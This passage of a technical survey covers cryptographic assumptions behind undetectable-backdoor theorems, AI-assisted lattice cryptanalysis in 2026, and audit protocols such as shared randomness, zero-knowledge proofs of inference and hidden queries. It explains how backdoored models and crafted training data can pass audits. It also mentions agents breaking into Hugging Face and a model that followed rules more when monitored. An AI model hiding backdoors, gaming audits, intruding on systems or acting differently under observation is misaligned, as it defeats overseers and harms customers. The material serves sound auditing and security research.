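The existence of one-way functions is the weakest of the standard cryptographic assumptions. LWE, LPN and the hardness of factoring each imply it, and nobody knows how to prove that it implies any of them. iO alone does not imply one-way functions. If P equaled NP, an efficient program could obfuscate any circuit perfectly by replacing it with the first equivalent circuit in alphabetical order, but one-way functions would not exist. The theorems about obfuscated networks therefore assume both iO and one-way functions.

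Key exchange appears to need more than one-way functions. Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed in 1989 that it can't be built from a one-way function used as a black box. Two agents who start without a shared secret and hide their conversation from an efficient auditor have carried out a key exchange, so the theorem about them very likely needs a stronger assumption than one-way functions.

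If LWE is hard, public-key encryption is possible. In 2022, Aparna Gupte, Neekon Vafa and Vinod Vaikuntanathan proved that CLWE is then hard too. Nobody knows a general reduction between LWE and LPN in either direction, or between either of them and planted clique. A fast algorithm for LWE would therefore not undermine the results based on LPN and sparse PCA unless the same idea also worked on those problems.

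Regev's worst-case to average-case reduction also supports LWE, by showing that random LWE instances are not an easy special case. An algorithm that solves random instances would give a quantum algorithm that decides, for every lattice, whether the shortest non-zero vector is below some length or longer by at least a given polynomial factor.

The reduction does not prove that lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and it loses too much efficiency to establish much about the security of any particular key size. For LWE with extra algebraic structure, the reductions start only from lattices with the same structure, so they do not rule out an algorithm that exploits it. Planted clique, sparse PCA and LPN at the usual noise levels have no comparable reduction.

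### The lattice papers of November 2026

Such an algorithm appeared on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published four papers on lattices. An internal research version of its Claude model found the results, according to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026). Anthropic released the results with proofs written in Lean, a proof checker.

The attack concerns Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. In these versions of LWE, the matrix A consists of blocks that follow a pattern from polynomial multiplication. Only n numbers determine all n² entries of a block, which makes keys much shorter. The US standards ML-KEM, for encryption, and ML-DSA, for signatures, are based on Module-LWE.

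The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day. It gives the running time on a quantum computer as

n^(poly(k)·log n),

where n is the degree, or block size, and k is the rank, which measures the number of blocks. For a fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, whereas the best earlier attacks were believed to take exponential time.

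CIRG estimates that using the new attack on even the smallest versions of the two standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so the older attacks are still much faster. For n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2⁶⁴, but that isn't the work needed to break ML-KEM, because the expression leaves out constants and the effect of k. The standards also raise security by increasing k and keeping n at 256, while the attack's advantage appears only as n grows.

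Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, concludes that Ring-LWE and Module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", and adds that constants often improve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now. These judgements are compatible because Aaronson describes how the problems scale, while Ryan describes keys of a fixed size. CIRG expects better versions of the attack soon, but whether they will threaten real keys is an open question.

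The other three papers support lattice cryptography. CIRG reports that they strengthen the theoretical basis for unstructured lattices in particular. It also reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices and no better classical attack on mainstream systems of either kind. CIRG considers this meaningful evidence for unstructured lattices. Its strength depends on how hard Anthropic searched, and CIRG asks AI companies to publish what they tried and how much effort they put in.

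None of the results in the table relies on a structured lattice. The CLWE backdoor uses independent Gaussian vectors, the statistically close backdoor uses a matrix of independent Gaussian numbers, and both rest on unstructured LWE. Structured lattices would enter only if someone chose components that use them. For example, a signature backdoor could use ML-DSA, but its theorem holds for any secure signature scheme. Gluch and Goldwasser use fully homomorphic encryption to separate mitigation from detection. Practical versions of this encryption tend to rely on Ring-LWE, but the theorem does not require those versions.

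A quasi-polynomial attack on Ring-LWE would not formally invalidate even a theorem that did use Ring-LWE, because these theorems cover auditors who run in polynomial time and the attack is slower than that. Researchers still use planted clique to prove hardness, although it has always had a quasi-polynomial algorithm.

Other evidence also suggests that structure is a risk. *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE* (Ogilvie, 2026) shows that symmetries in common versions of Module-LWE allow better attacks at realistic key sizes than the corresponding attacks on plain LWE.

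The security of unstructured LWE also came into question in August 2026, when a draft paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem whose solution would break LWE. The alarm lasted about a week, and the attack now appears to have failed, according to *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever.

### When an exact exponent turns out to be wrong

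Several conjectures outside cryptography were disproved in October 2026. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted two that had supported hundreds of results about running times, using a proof produced by an internal Anthropic model. The 3SUM hypothesis was that finding three numbers that add up to zero in a list of n numbers takes about n² steps. The other conjecture was that finding the shortest paths between all pairs of points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. The proof lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement reduces the number of steps by about 1%, ignoring constants.

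Later that month, OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which dates from 1999. ETH concerns 3SAT, the problem of finding values for n variables that satisfy a logical formula whose clauses have three parts each. It states that every algorithm for 3SAT needs at least 2^(εn) steps for some constant ε > 0. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms, by OpenAI and Anthropic, as

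2^O(n·log log n / √log n).

For a million variables, log log n / √log n is about 0.97, so the formula gives almost no saving, even ignoring constant factors. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

Brunner and colleagues show that many results based on ETH still hold under an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, with only an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. This hypothesis rules out only algorithms that run in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for some constant ε > 0.

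No theorem in the table assumes 3SUM, ETH or the shortest-paths hypothesis, but the failure of those hypotheses is a warning, because experts had trusted them for decades. It also shows that assuming an exact exponent is riskier than assuming only that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Most of the audit theorems need the weaker kind of assumption. The parity-check watermark is an exception if its security depends on LPN alone, because LPN must then resist attacks of about 2^√n steps. Constructions of iO also generally assume more than polynomial hardness.

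Attacks on LPN and LWE have also improved, though not enough to contradict these assumptions. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026) describes a 2003 algorithm that solves LPN in 2^O(n/log n) steps, given about as many equations. For n = 10,000, n/log₂ n is about 750 and √n is 100, so the algorithm is far slower than the attacks the watermark has to resist.

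One algorithm proves that no solution satisfies much more than half the equations in a random set. The sum-of-squares method, a powerful general technique, provably cannot match it. Proofs that rule out a broad family of methods, like those cited for the CLWE backdoor, can therefore miss faster algorithms of a different kind.

*A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) and *Provably Subexponential Algorithms for Bounded-Error LWE with Few Samples* (Lin and Vasudevan, 2026) give algorithms for unstructured LWE that run in time about 2^(n/ln ln n), up to a constant in the exponent. Their proofs rely on no unproved assumption. But ln ln n grows very slowly, from 1.9 at n = 1,000 to 3 at about n = 500 million. Both algorithms also need either unusually small errors or an unusually large modulus, so they do not cover Vardi's version, in which the errors grow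 like √n and the modulus like n².

One attack builds on the refutation of ETH. ChatGPT wrote Smart (2026), *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, at the prompting of the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It treats Ring-LWE with secrets made of bits and errors drawn uniformly from W consecutive integers. The result is conditional on a theorem about tensor networks, which the paper takes from the preprints on ETH and on elliptic curves. With one sample, the running time is

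2^O(nr/√log(nr)), where r = ⌈log₂ W⌉ + 2.

For n = 1,024 and W = 8, the exponent is about 1,460 if the hidden constant is 1, whereas trying every possible secret would take only 2¹⁰²⁴ attempts. According to the paper, astronomical thresholds rule out any practical benefit.

### Attacks on particular schemes

AI systems have had more practical success against particular schemes than against the main assumptions. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Mythos had, in 60 hours of work, effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains that HAWK relies on the module lattice isomorphism problem rather than LWE. None of the audit theorems uses the module lattice problem.

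AI also helped people factor RSA-260 and RSA-896, two numbers from a public challenge. Privacy International's *Mathematics, cryptography and AI* attributes this to computing power rather than a new mathematical weakness. The 1996 time-lock puzzle uses the same kind of number, so an 896-bit modulus no longer protects a puzzle against a determined auditor. Factoring a 2,048-bit modulus would take tens of billions of times as much work, according to the usual formula for the best known classical method.

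A filter that has to answer in seconds could not factor a new modulus for each prompt. But if every harmful prompt used the same modulus, the auditor could factor it once in advance and build the shortcut into the filter.

In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) used AI agents to look for flaws in published cryptographic constructions and checked each candidate flaw with exact calculations. Eight constructions failed at settings or on claims that their designers had published. All the flaws were in the constructions themselves and left the underlying assumptions intact. For example, one signature scheme's hash gave two different messages the same value, so a signature on one would also be valid for the other.

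Some of the failures occurred because random values did not have the distribution that the designers claimed. This mistake would be serious for a white-box backdoor, which is undetectable only if its weights have the right distribution. An auditor may therefore have more success looking for errors in a particular implementation than trying to solve LWE.

How far to trust an assumption also depends on how much effort people have spent trying to break it. For *Measuring Cryptanalytic Effort*, Green (2026) oversaw an AI-run study of 2,877 publications on attacks. The study estimates that lattices have received about 1.7 times as much public research effort as elliptic curves (1.3 to 2.6 times, depending on the counting method). The permuted codes conjecture dates only from 2025, so it has had very little scrutiny by comparison.

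### What a broken assumption would change

If an assumption turned out to be false, the proof that depends on it would no longer show that the audit is hard, but the audit might still be infeasible. The reductions turn a successful auditor into an algorithm for the hard problem, and an algorithm for that problem may not help anyone carry out the audit. Even if it did, the algorithm that disproved the assumption might be far too slow, or need a quantum computer that the auditor does not have.

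Breaking an assumption would affect some results more than others. An efficient attack on one signature scheme would let testers who knew the public key forge triggers for backdoors that use that scheme, but the black-box theorem would hold as long as some one-way function still existed.

A practical algorithm for CLWE would help a white-box auditor more directly, because the secret vector is hidden in the weights. The auditor would still have to adapt the algorithm to the network and identify which coordinates hold the pattern.

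For the statistically close backdoor, the outcome could be worse for customers. The planted matrix would be just as hard to notice, but an efficient algorithm for the perceptron problem would let anyone produce colliding inputs for both honest and backdoored networks. An honest developer could no longer use a planted vector to prove it trained the model, because others could find a vector that passes the same check.

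If someone breaks the relevant form of LPN in ten years, an auditor who kept the transcripts could test them for conversations hidden by the known method. Messages that are statistically close to honest ones would stay hidden even then. Watermarks would likewise stop being undetectable if the assumption behind them were broken. The permuted-code watermark would still survive edits within its limit, because that guarantee holds even against unlimited computing power.

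In the unlearning system of Eisenhofer and colleagues, a supplier who could find two datasets with the same fingerprint could pass every check while keeping the records it was supposed to delete.

### Real models have a fixed size

An asymptotic theorem describes what happens as sizes grow without limit, so an auditor can't use it to determine whether a particular model is safe. The lattice attack of November 2026 is asymptotically efficient but useless against current keys. A proof of hardness can likewise fail to apply at the sizes used in practice. For example, Wang and colleagues detected the parity-check watermark in about four million operations.

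The difficulty of finding the CLWE backdoor depends on how many input coordinates carry the pattern. The smallest version of ML-KEM has a secret of 512 numbers, and an image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so a hard lattice problem could fit in the image. The bank's loan classifier might have only 30 inputs. Known algorithms for such problems take time exponential in the dimension, and 2³⁰ is only about a billion, so an auditor with the classifier's weights could probably find a planted direction.

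The signature backdoor needs much less space. Thirty inputs stored as 32-bit numbers contain 960 bits, enough to hold a 512-bit signature from Ed25519, a widely used scheme. For a small classifier like this one, access to the weights could therefore help the bank much more than the asymptotic theorems suggest, but black-box testing remains as limited as before.

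## What can an auditor guarantee if the developer must supply proof?

The backdoor theorems favor the developer when the auditor has to find the fault in a submitted model. An auditor with enough authority can instead reject any model that arrives without evidence of how the developer made it or how well it performs. Honest developers must be able to produce this evidence (completeness), and dishonest ones must almost never be able to (soundness). Computationally hard problems then help the auditor by preventing the developer from forging the evidence, as in proofs of unlearning.

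In exchange, honest developers have to do extra work, and the guarantee extends only to the statement they prove.

### Random numbers that the developer cannot choose

A proof of correct training misses the CLWE backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues unless it also covers the random numbers. A standard cryptographic method lets the developer and the auditor choose them together:

1. The developer picks a random string a and publishes a commitment to it, which hides a but can later be opened in only one way.
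2. The auditor publishes a random string b.
3. The developer reveals a, and both sides combine the two strings, bit by bit, into a seed.
4. A fixed pseudorandom generator expands the seed into every random number that training uses.

Neither side can control the seed, because the developer fixes *a* before seeing *b* and the auditor chooses *b* without knowing *a*. If the developer refuses to reveal *a*, the auditor should count the audit as failed. Otherwise, the developer could restart until it liked the result.

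The CLWE backdoor requires every hidden vector's product with the secret vector s to be close to half an odd number. A random vector's product is within 0.01 of such a number about 2% of the time. If s is chosen in advance, the chance that 1,000 random vectors all meet this condition is about 1 in 10¹⁶⁹⁹. In the statistically close construction, an honest matrix usually has a suitable secret vector. But with a shared seed, the developer has to search for that vector like everyone else, which is infeasible if the underlying lattice problem is hard.

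The auditor need not take part in person if the seed comes from a public source. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes it from the latest block of a blockchain, which nobody can predict, so a model prepared in advance would not match the seed. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) computes the seed from the dataset and uses the seed to fix the initial weights and the order of the data. This makes it much harder to forge a training log in which different data lead to the same weights. The last examples in the random order can also serve as a test set that the developer did not pick. But unless the seed also includes a value the developer cannot predict, the developer could keep altering one record slightly and recomputing the seed until it gets an order it likes.

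An auditor with enough computing power can use the seed to repeat the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports exact replication between every pair of three types of graphics processor. Sharing a seed was not enough, because the software PyTorch generates large arrays of random numbers in parallel, so the researchers had to build these arrays from pieces of at most 40,960 numbers.

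Testing the random numbers cannot replace controlling their source. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) describes a tool that enforces rules about random number generators with a moderate slowdown. The tool can also test the quality of the numbers during training, with a significant slowdown, but if CLWE is hard, the backdoored numbers pass every efficient test of this kind. Even when the random numbers are verified, the developer can still poison the data, or edit the weights after training if nobody checks that the delivered model is the one that training produced.

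### Proof that a model is close to the best possible

A customer may care less about how the developer trained a model than about whether a better one was available. Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff formalised this question as *PAC verification*, according to *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024). PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of learning from examples. The auditor exchanges messages with an untrusted developer and should accept a model only if its error is within a margin ε of the lowest error in an agreed class of models. The developer may train the model in any way.

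An auditor can use about 26,500 random examples to estimate a model's error to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, however large the model is. But the auditor needs the developer's help to show that no other model in the class does much better.

Suppose customers fall into d types, and the class contains every rule that approves some types and rejects the others. The bank needs on the order of d/ε² records to find a nearly optimal rule from scratch, because it has to learn which outcome is more common in each type. If the developer supplies a table of how many customers of each type repay and how many default, the bank can calculate the lowest possible error from the table and needs data only to check that the table is accurate. By standard results on testing distributions, this check takes about √d/ε² records. With a million types and ε = 0.1, that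 is about 100,000 records instead of 100 million, ignoring constants.

The developer still needs all the data required for learning. How many examples the auditor saves depends on the hypothesis class, and for some classes checking a model takes about as many as learning one. The guarantee covers average error, which a signature backdoor hardly changes, so a backdoored model can pass.

### Models that prove individual answers

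A model that is accurate on average can still be wrong on the one answer someone depends on. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe *self-proving models*, an idea from work by Amit and others, in which a model must prove to a separate verification program that its answer is correct.

For example, a model might output 53 as the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159, with the equation 212 − 159 = 53 as proof. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 53. The check does not depend on how the model found the answer.

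The model must produce proofs that convince the verifier for most inputs from a given distribution (completeness). For every input, the verifier must reject a wrong answer with high probability, whatever the model does (soundness). Developers can train the model on proofs that the verifier has accepted, or let it attempt proofs and reward it whenever the verifier accepts one. The second method closely resembles the reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards that developers already use for language models.

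Soundness does not depend on how the model was trained, so it holds even for a model with an undetectable backdoor. A trigger could make the model fail to prove its answer, or output a different correct answer where several exist, but it could not reliably get a wrong answer accepted. However, someone has to write an efficient verifier and make sure it is correct. This is feasible for some tasks in mathematics and programming, but not for predicting whether a loan applicant will repay, because no verifier can confirm that on the day of the application.

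### What cryptographic proofs cost in 2026

Even if the auditor has no way to verify the model's answers, the developer can still prove facts about the computation. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights and proves that the committed model gave a certain answer or reached a certain test score. If the proof is zero-knowledge, the weights stay secret.

It is now possible to prove that a very large model gave a certain answer. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which would expose a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that producing the proof takes 70 to 95 times the resources needed to run the model. By default, the proof covers only a single token, the most likely next one.

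*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves whole replies, including the random choices between words, at 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, or about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and issuing about 20,000 of them would leak the provider's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

Proof systems of this kind work with integers, so the provider has to serve an integer version of its model. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agrees with the original on the most likely next token at only 86.3% of positions, so certifying one version does not certify the other.

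Proving an entire training run is much harder. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes for each training step of VGG-11, an older image network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years. *zkLLMPoT* therefore proves only the result of a test. The auditor chooses what to measure, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor only then reveals the test data. The computation needed for this proof does not depend on how long training took. The test could measure accuracy, a difference between groups, or how well the model predicts a particular record, which may indicate memorisation.

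| What the developer proves | System | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training step | Kaizen | VGG-11 network | About 15 minutes | Not given |
| Score on test data | Liang and colleagues | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41 to 59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Score on test data | Liang and colleagues | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| Model's output in a 4,096-token sequence | Solberg | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |
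| One token after a 1,024-token prompt | FlashProve | 400.7 billion | 58.8 seconds | About 21 seconds |

The times for test scores come from benchmarks of the main operations, so complete proofs would take longer. The FlashProve times come from *Maverick* (2026), which offers a check that takes less computation but requires the client to stay involved. With this check, the server only runs the model, and the client stores 3.3 GB of data instead of about 400 GB of weights.

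Weaker assumptions about cheating can also reduce the computing time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to the network's internal values and reveal a small sample of them. Committing takes 5.8 milliseconds, whereas the older system zkLLM needs 388 seconds to prove an answer from a 7-billion-parameter model. But the method's security rests partly on experiments on how separable those internal values are, and that evidence has had far less scrutiny than LWE.

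If the bank's supplier has to attach a proof to every loan decision showing that it came from the audited model, the supplier cannot pass an audit with one model and then use another. The proof does not rule out a backdoor, because it is just as valid for a backdoored model as for a clean one.

### Passing the audit by designing the training data

The order of commitment and testing turns out to be critical. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show that a provider who sees the audit data first can pass with a nearly useless model, even if it proves that it carried out every step of training correctly. For a decision tree, the attack works as follows:

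1. Put the audit examples into the training data with their correct labels.
2. For each one, add near-copies in which a single feature is slightly higher or lower, and label them all "deny".
3. Train the tree honestly until every leaf contains only one label.

The tree is right about every audit example but denies anyone else who is not almost identical to an audit example it approves. With 1,000 audit examples and 30 features, the provider needs 60,000 near-copies. In experiments with variations of this attack, models passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but were less than 30% accurate on fresh data from the same source. Adding extra copies of the audit examples also made the training data pass a standard statistical test for differences from the audit data.

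A similar attack defeats fairness audits. The provider assigns random labels to the audit examples and labels the near-copies by sex or another protected attribute. The resulting models showed almost no gap between groups in the audit but almost the largest possible gap on other data.

Certificates of differential privacy fail for a different reason. Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can affect a trained model, usually by adding noise in proportion to the influence of a single record. A provider can enter someone's record ten times, which gives that person up to ten times the influence with no more noise. The provider can still prove truthfully that it ran the private training algorithm, and it doesn't need to know about the audit in advance.

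Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes. Three were vulnerable as described, three would be vulnerable if auditors followed the designers' suggestion to use public datasets, and three resisted the attack. The cryptography in these schemes is sound, but it proves only how the model behaves on one dataset, and the auditor wants to know how the model behaves on the population.

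The repaired definition requires the audit to reject, with high probability, any committed model that clearly lacks the property on the population, however the provider produced it. Luck and colleagues prove that a simple protocol meets this requirement. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh random data, and the provider gives a zero-knowledge proof of the model's result on those data.

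Suppose the highest acceptable error rate is t and the auditor draws n examples. The auditor accepts if the measured error is at most t + δ, where δ is a margin for chance. The probability of failing a model whose true error is at most t, or of passing one whose true error exceeds t + 2δ, is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With t = 5%, δ = 2% and 10,000 examples, the auditor passes models with a measured error of up to 7% and can be confident that their true error is at most 9%. The risk of a mistake is below 0.07% in either direction. Halving δ requires four times as many examples. If each of the 10,000 examples took 50 seconds to prove, roughly the time for Liang and colleagues' smaller models, the proofs would take just under six days on one machine.

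Fresh data may be harder to obtain than computing time. An auditor cannot safely reuse a test set once a provider has seen much of it. For loans, the correct answer is known only after months or years, and only for people who received a loan. The protocol also does not solve the problem with differential privacy, because the provider has to choose the training data in that case. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record, which would expose duplicates, but they leave open how to do this efficiently and how to prove it secure.

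A model with the signature backdoor would also still pass an accuracy audit under this protocol.

### Hiding the auditor's questions

Many audits involve no commitment. The regulator sends test cases and the company returns answers, which may differ from those it gives its customers. According to a 2025 Reuters report cited in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026), Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, ran the same searches and deleted what it found.

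Fairness audits are especially easy to manipulate this way. If an audit has 200 cases from each of two groups, a company can hide a gap of one percentage point by changing only two answers.

Godinot and colleagues hide the test cases in a larger set. The auditor and the provider agree on a list of candidate cases, and the provider commits to an answer for each one. The auditor then picks a random subset and retrieves only those answers through *private information retrieval*, which lets someone read a database entry without revealing which one. To read an entry, the auditor sends an encrypted list with a 1 in the desired position and 0s elsewhere. The provider combines this list with the database without decrypting it, and the auditor decrypts the result to get the answer. The encryption relies on the hardness of LWE, which also keeps some backdoors hidden from auditors. A query to a one-gigabyte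 database takes about 0.12 seconds.

To catch false answers, the auditor includes some cases whose honest answers it already knows, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. If the provider has changed a share r of the answers, and each of k known cases escapes its notice with probability q, the auditor catches at least one false answer with probability

1 − (1 − qr)ᵏ.

In a test based on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, the provider tried to hide half of a 16.4-percentage-point gap between racial groups. In an ordinary audit, it had to change 39 of 1,389 answers. Godinot and colleagues calculated that it would have to change 156 of 2,778 if the queries were hidden. With 50 known cases, hiding the queries raised the chance of catching the provider from 68% to 90%. In a dataset of hate speech where one group was very small, the chance rose only from 1.5% to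 2.8%.

These improvements assume a very cautious provider. The theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass with the desired probability, but not the smallest such number. In the experiments, the provider erases the entire gap. A rough calculation with the normal distribution suggests that about 94 changes would give it an 80% chance of passing the COMPAS audit, and that the auditor would then catch it about 75% of the time. Hidden queries still leave the provider uncertain, but they may improve detection much less than reported.

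The provider also knows the full list of candidates, so it could answer all of them fairly and treat other people differently. Proofs that the same committed model makes the decisions about real customers would prevent this, with the overhead given above.

*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) instead lets the auditor compensate for false answers by choosing its questions carefully. The method compares members of different groups without reconstructing the model, which helps protect trade secrets. It tolerates a provider that falsifies answers when the auditor's estimate starts to look bad, as long as the provider falsifies each answer with probability below one half. A provider that controls all its answers has no obvious reason to stay below that limit.

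### How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

Auditors who cannot demand proofs must negotiate for access. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, and could not query the main model involved.

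Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors and measured how far one resource could replace another. The most useful resource depended on the task. When the auditor estimated a classifier's fairness gap, asking more questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditor's network was large enough. Access to the classifier's internal values reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because the gap is an average over outputs that the auditor can already see.

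Access mattered most when the developer reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.50, however much data or computing power they had. Seeing the raw score behind the answer raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, seeing the last hidden layer raised it by another 0.06, and seeing the first hidden layer by another 0.05.

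The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. With 3,000 labelled transcripts and no access to internal values, the average AUROC was 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, it was 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000. But the detectors generalized poorly to new kinds of lie. Even with full access and all the data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on these, and more training data sometimes made it worse.

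The first two tasks used small classifiers with five inputs and synthetic data, so the exact figures may not hold for deployed systems. The trade-offs also apply only to behaviour that nobody has hidden with cryptography, because extra questions would not reveal a signature backdoor and access to the weights would not reveal the CLWE backdoor.

### When the agreed procedure causes the harm

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan write a training run as Train(data, randomness) = h, where h is the finished model. A developer could fully prove this equation, and h might still be inaccurate, unfair or misaligned. The forged decision tree is an example, because every step of its training was correct.

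A proof about a property has a similar weakness. A classifier that approves applicants by tossing a coin approves two groups at the same rate on average, so it would pass an audit that only compares approval rates. The auditor has to decide which properties matter before asking for a proof, and the proof won't cover harms that nobody thought to measure.

The harm can also arise when nobody cheats. Even if Mitrani Hadida and colleagues had committed to their data, drawn the random numbers jointly with an auditor and proved every training step, their model would still have learned to follow rules much more often when monitored. To find the problem, the auditor would have had to test the committed model both with and without signs of monitoring.
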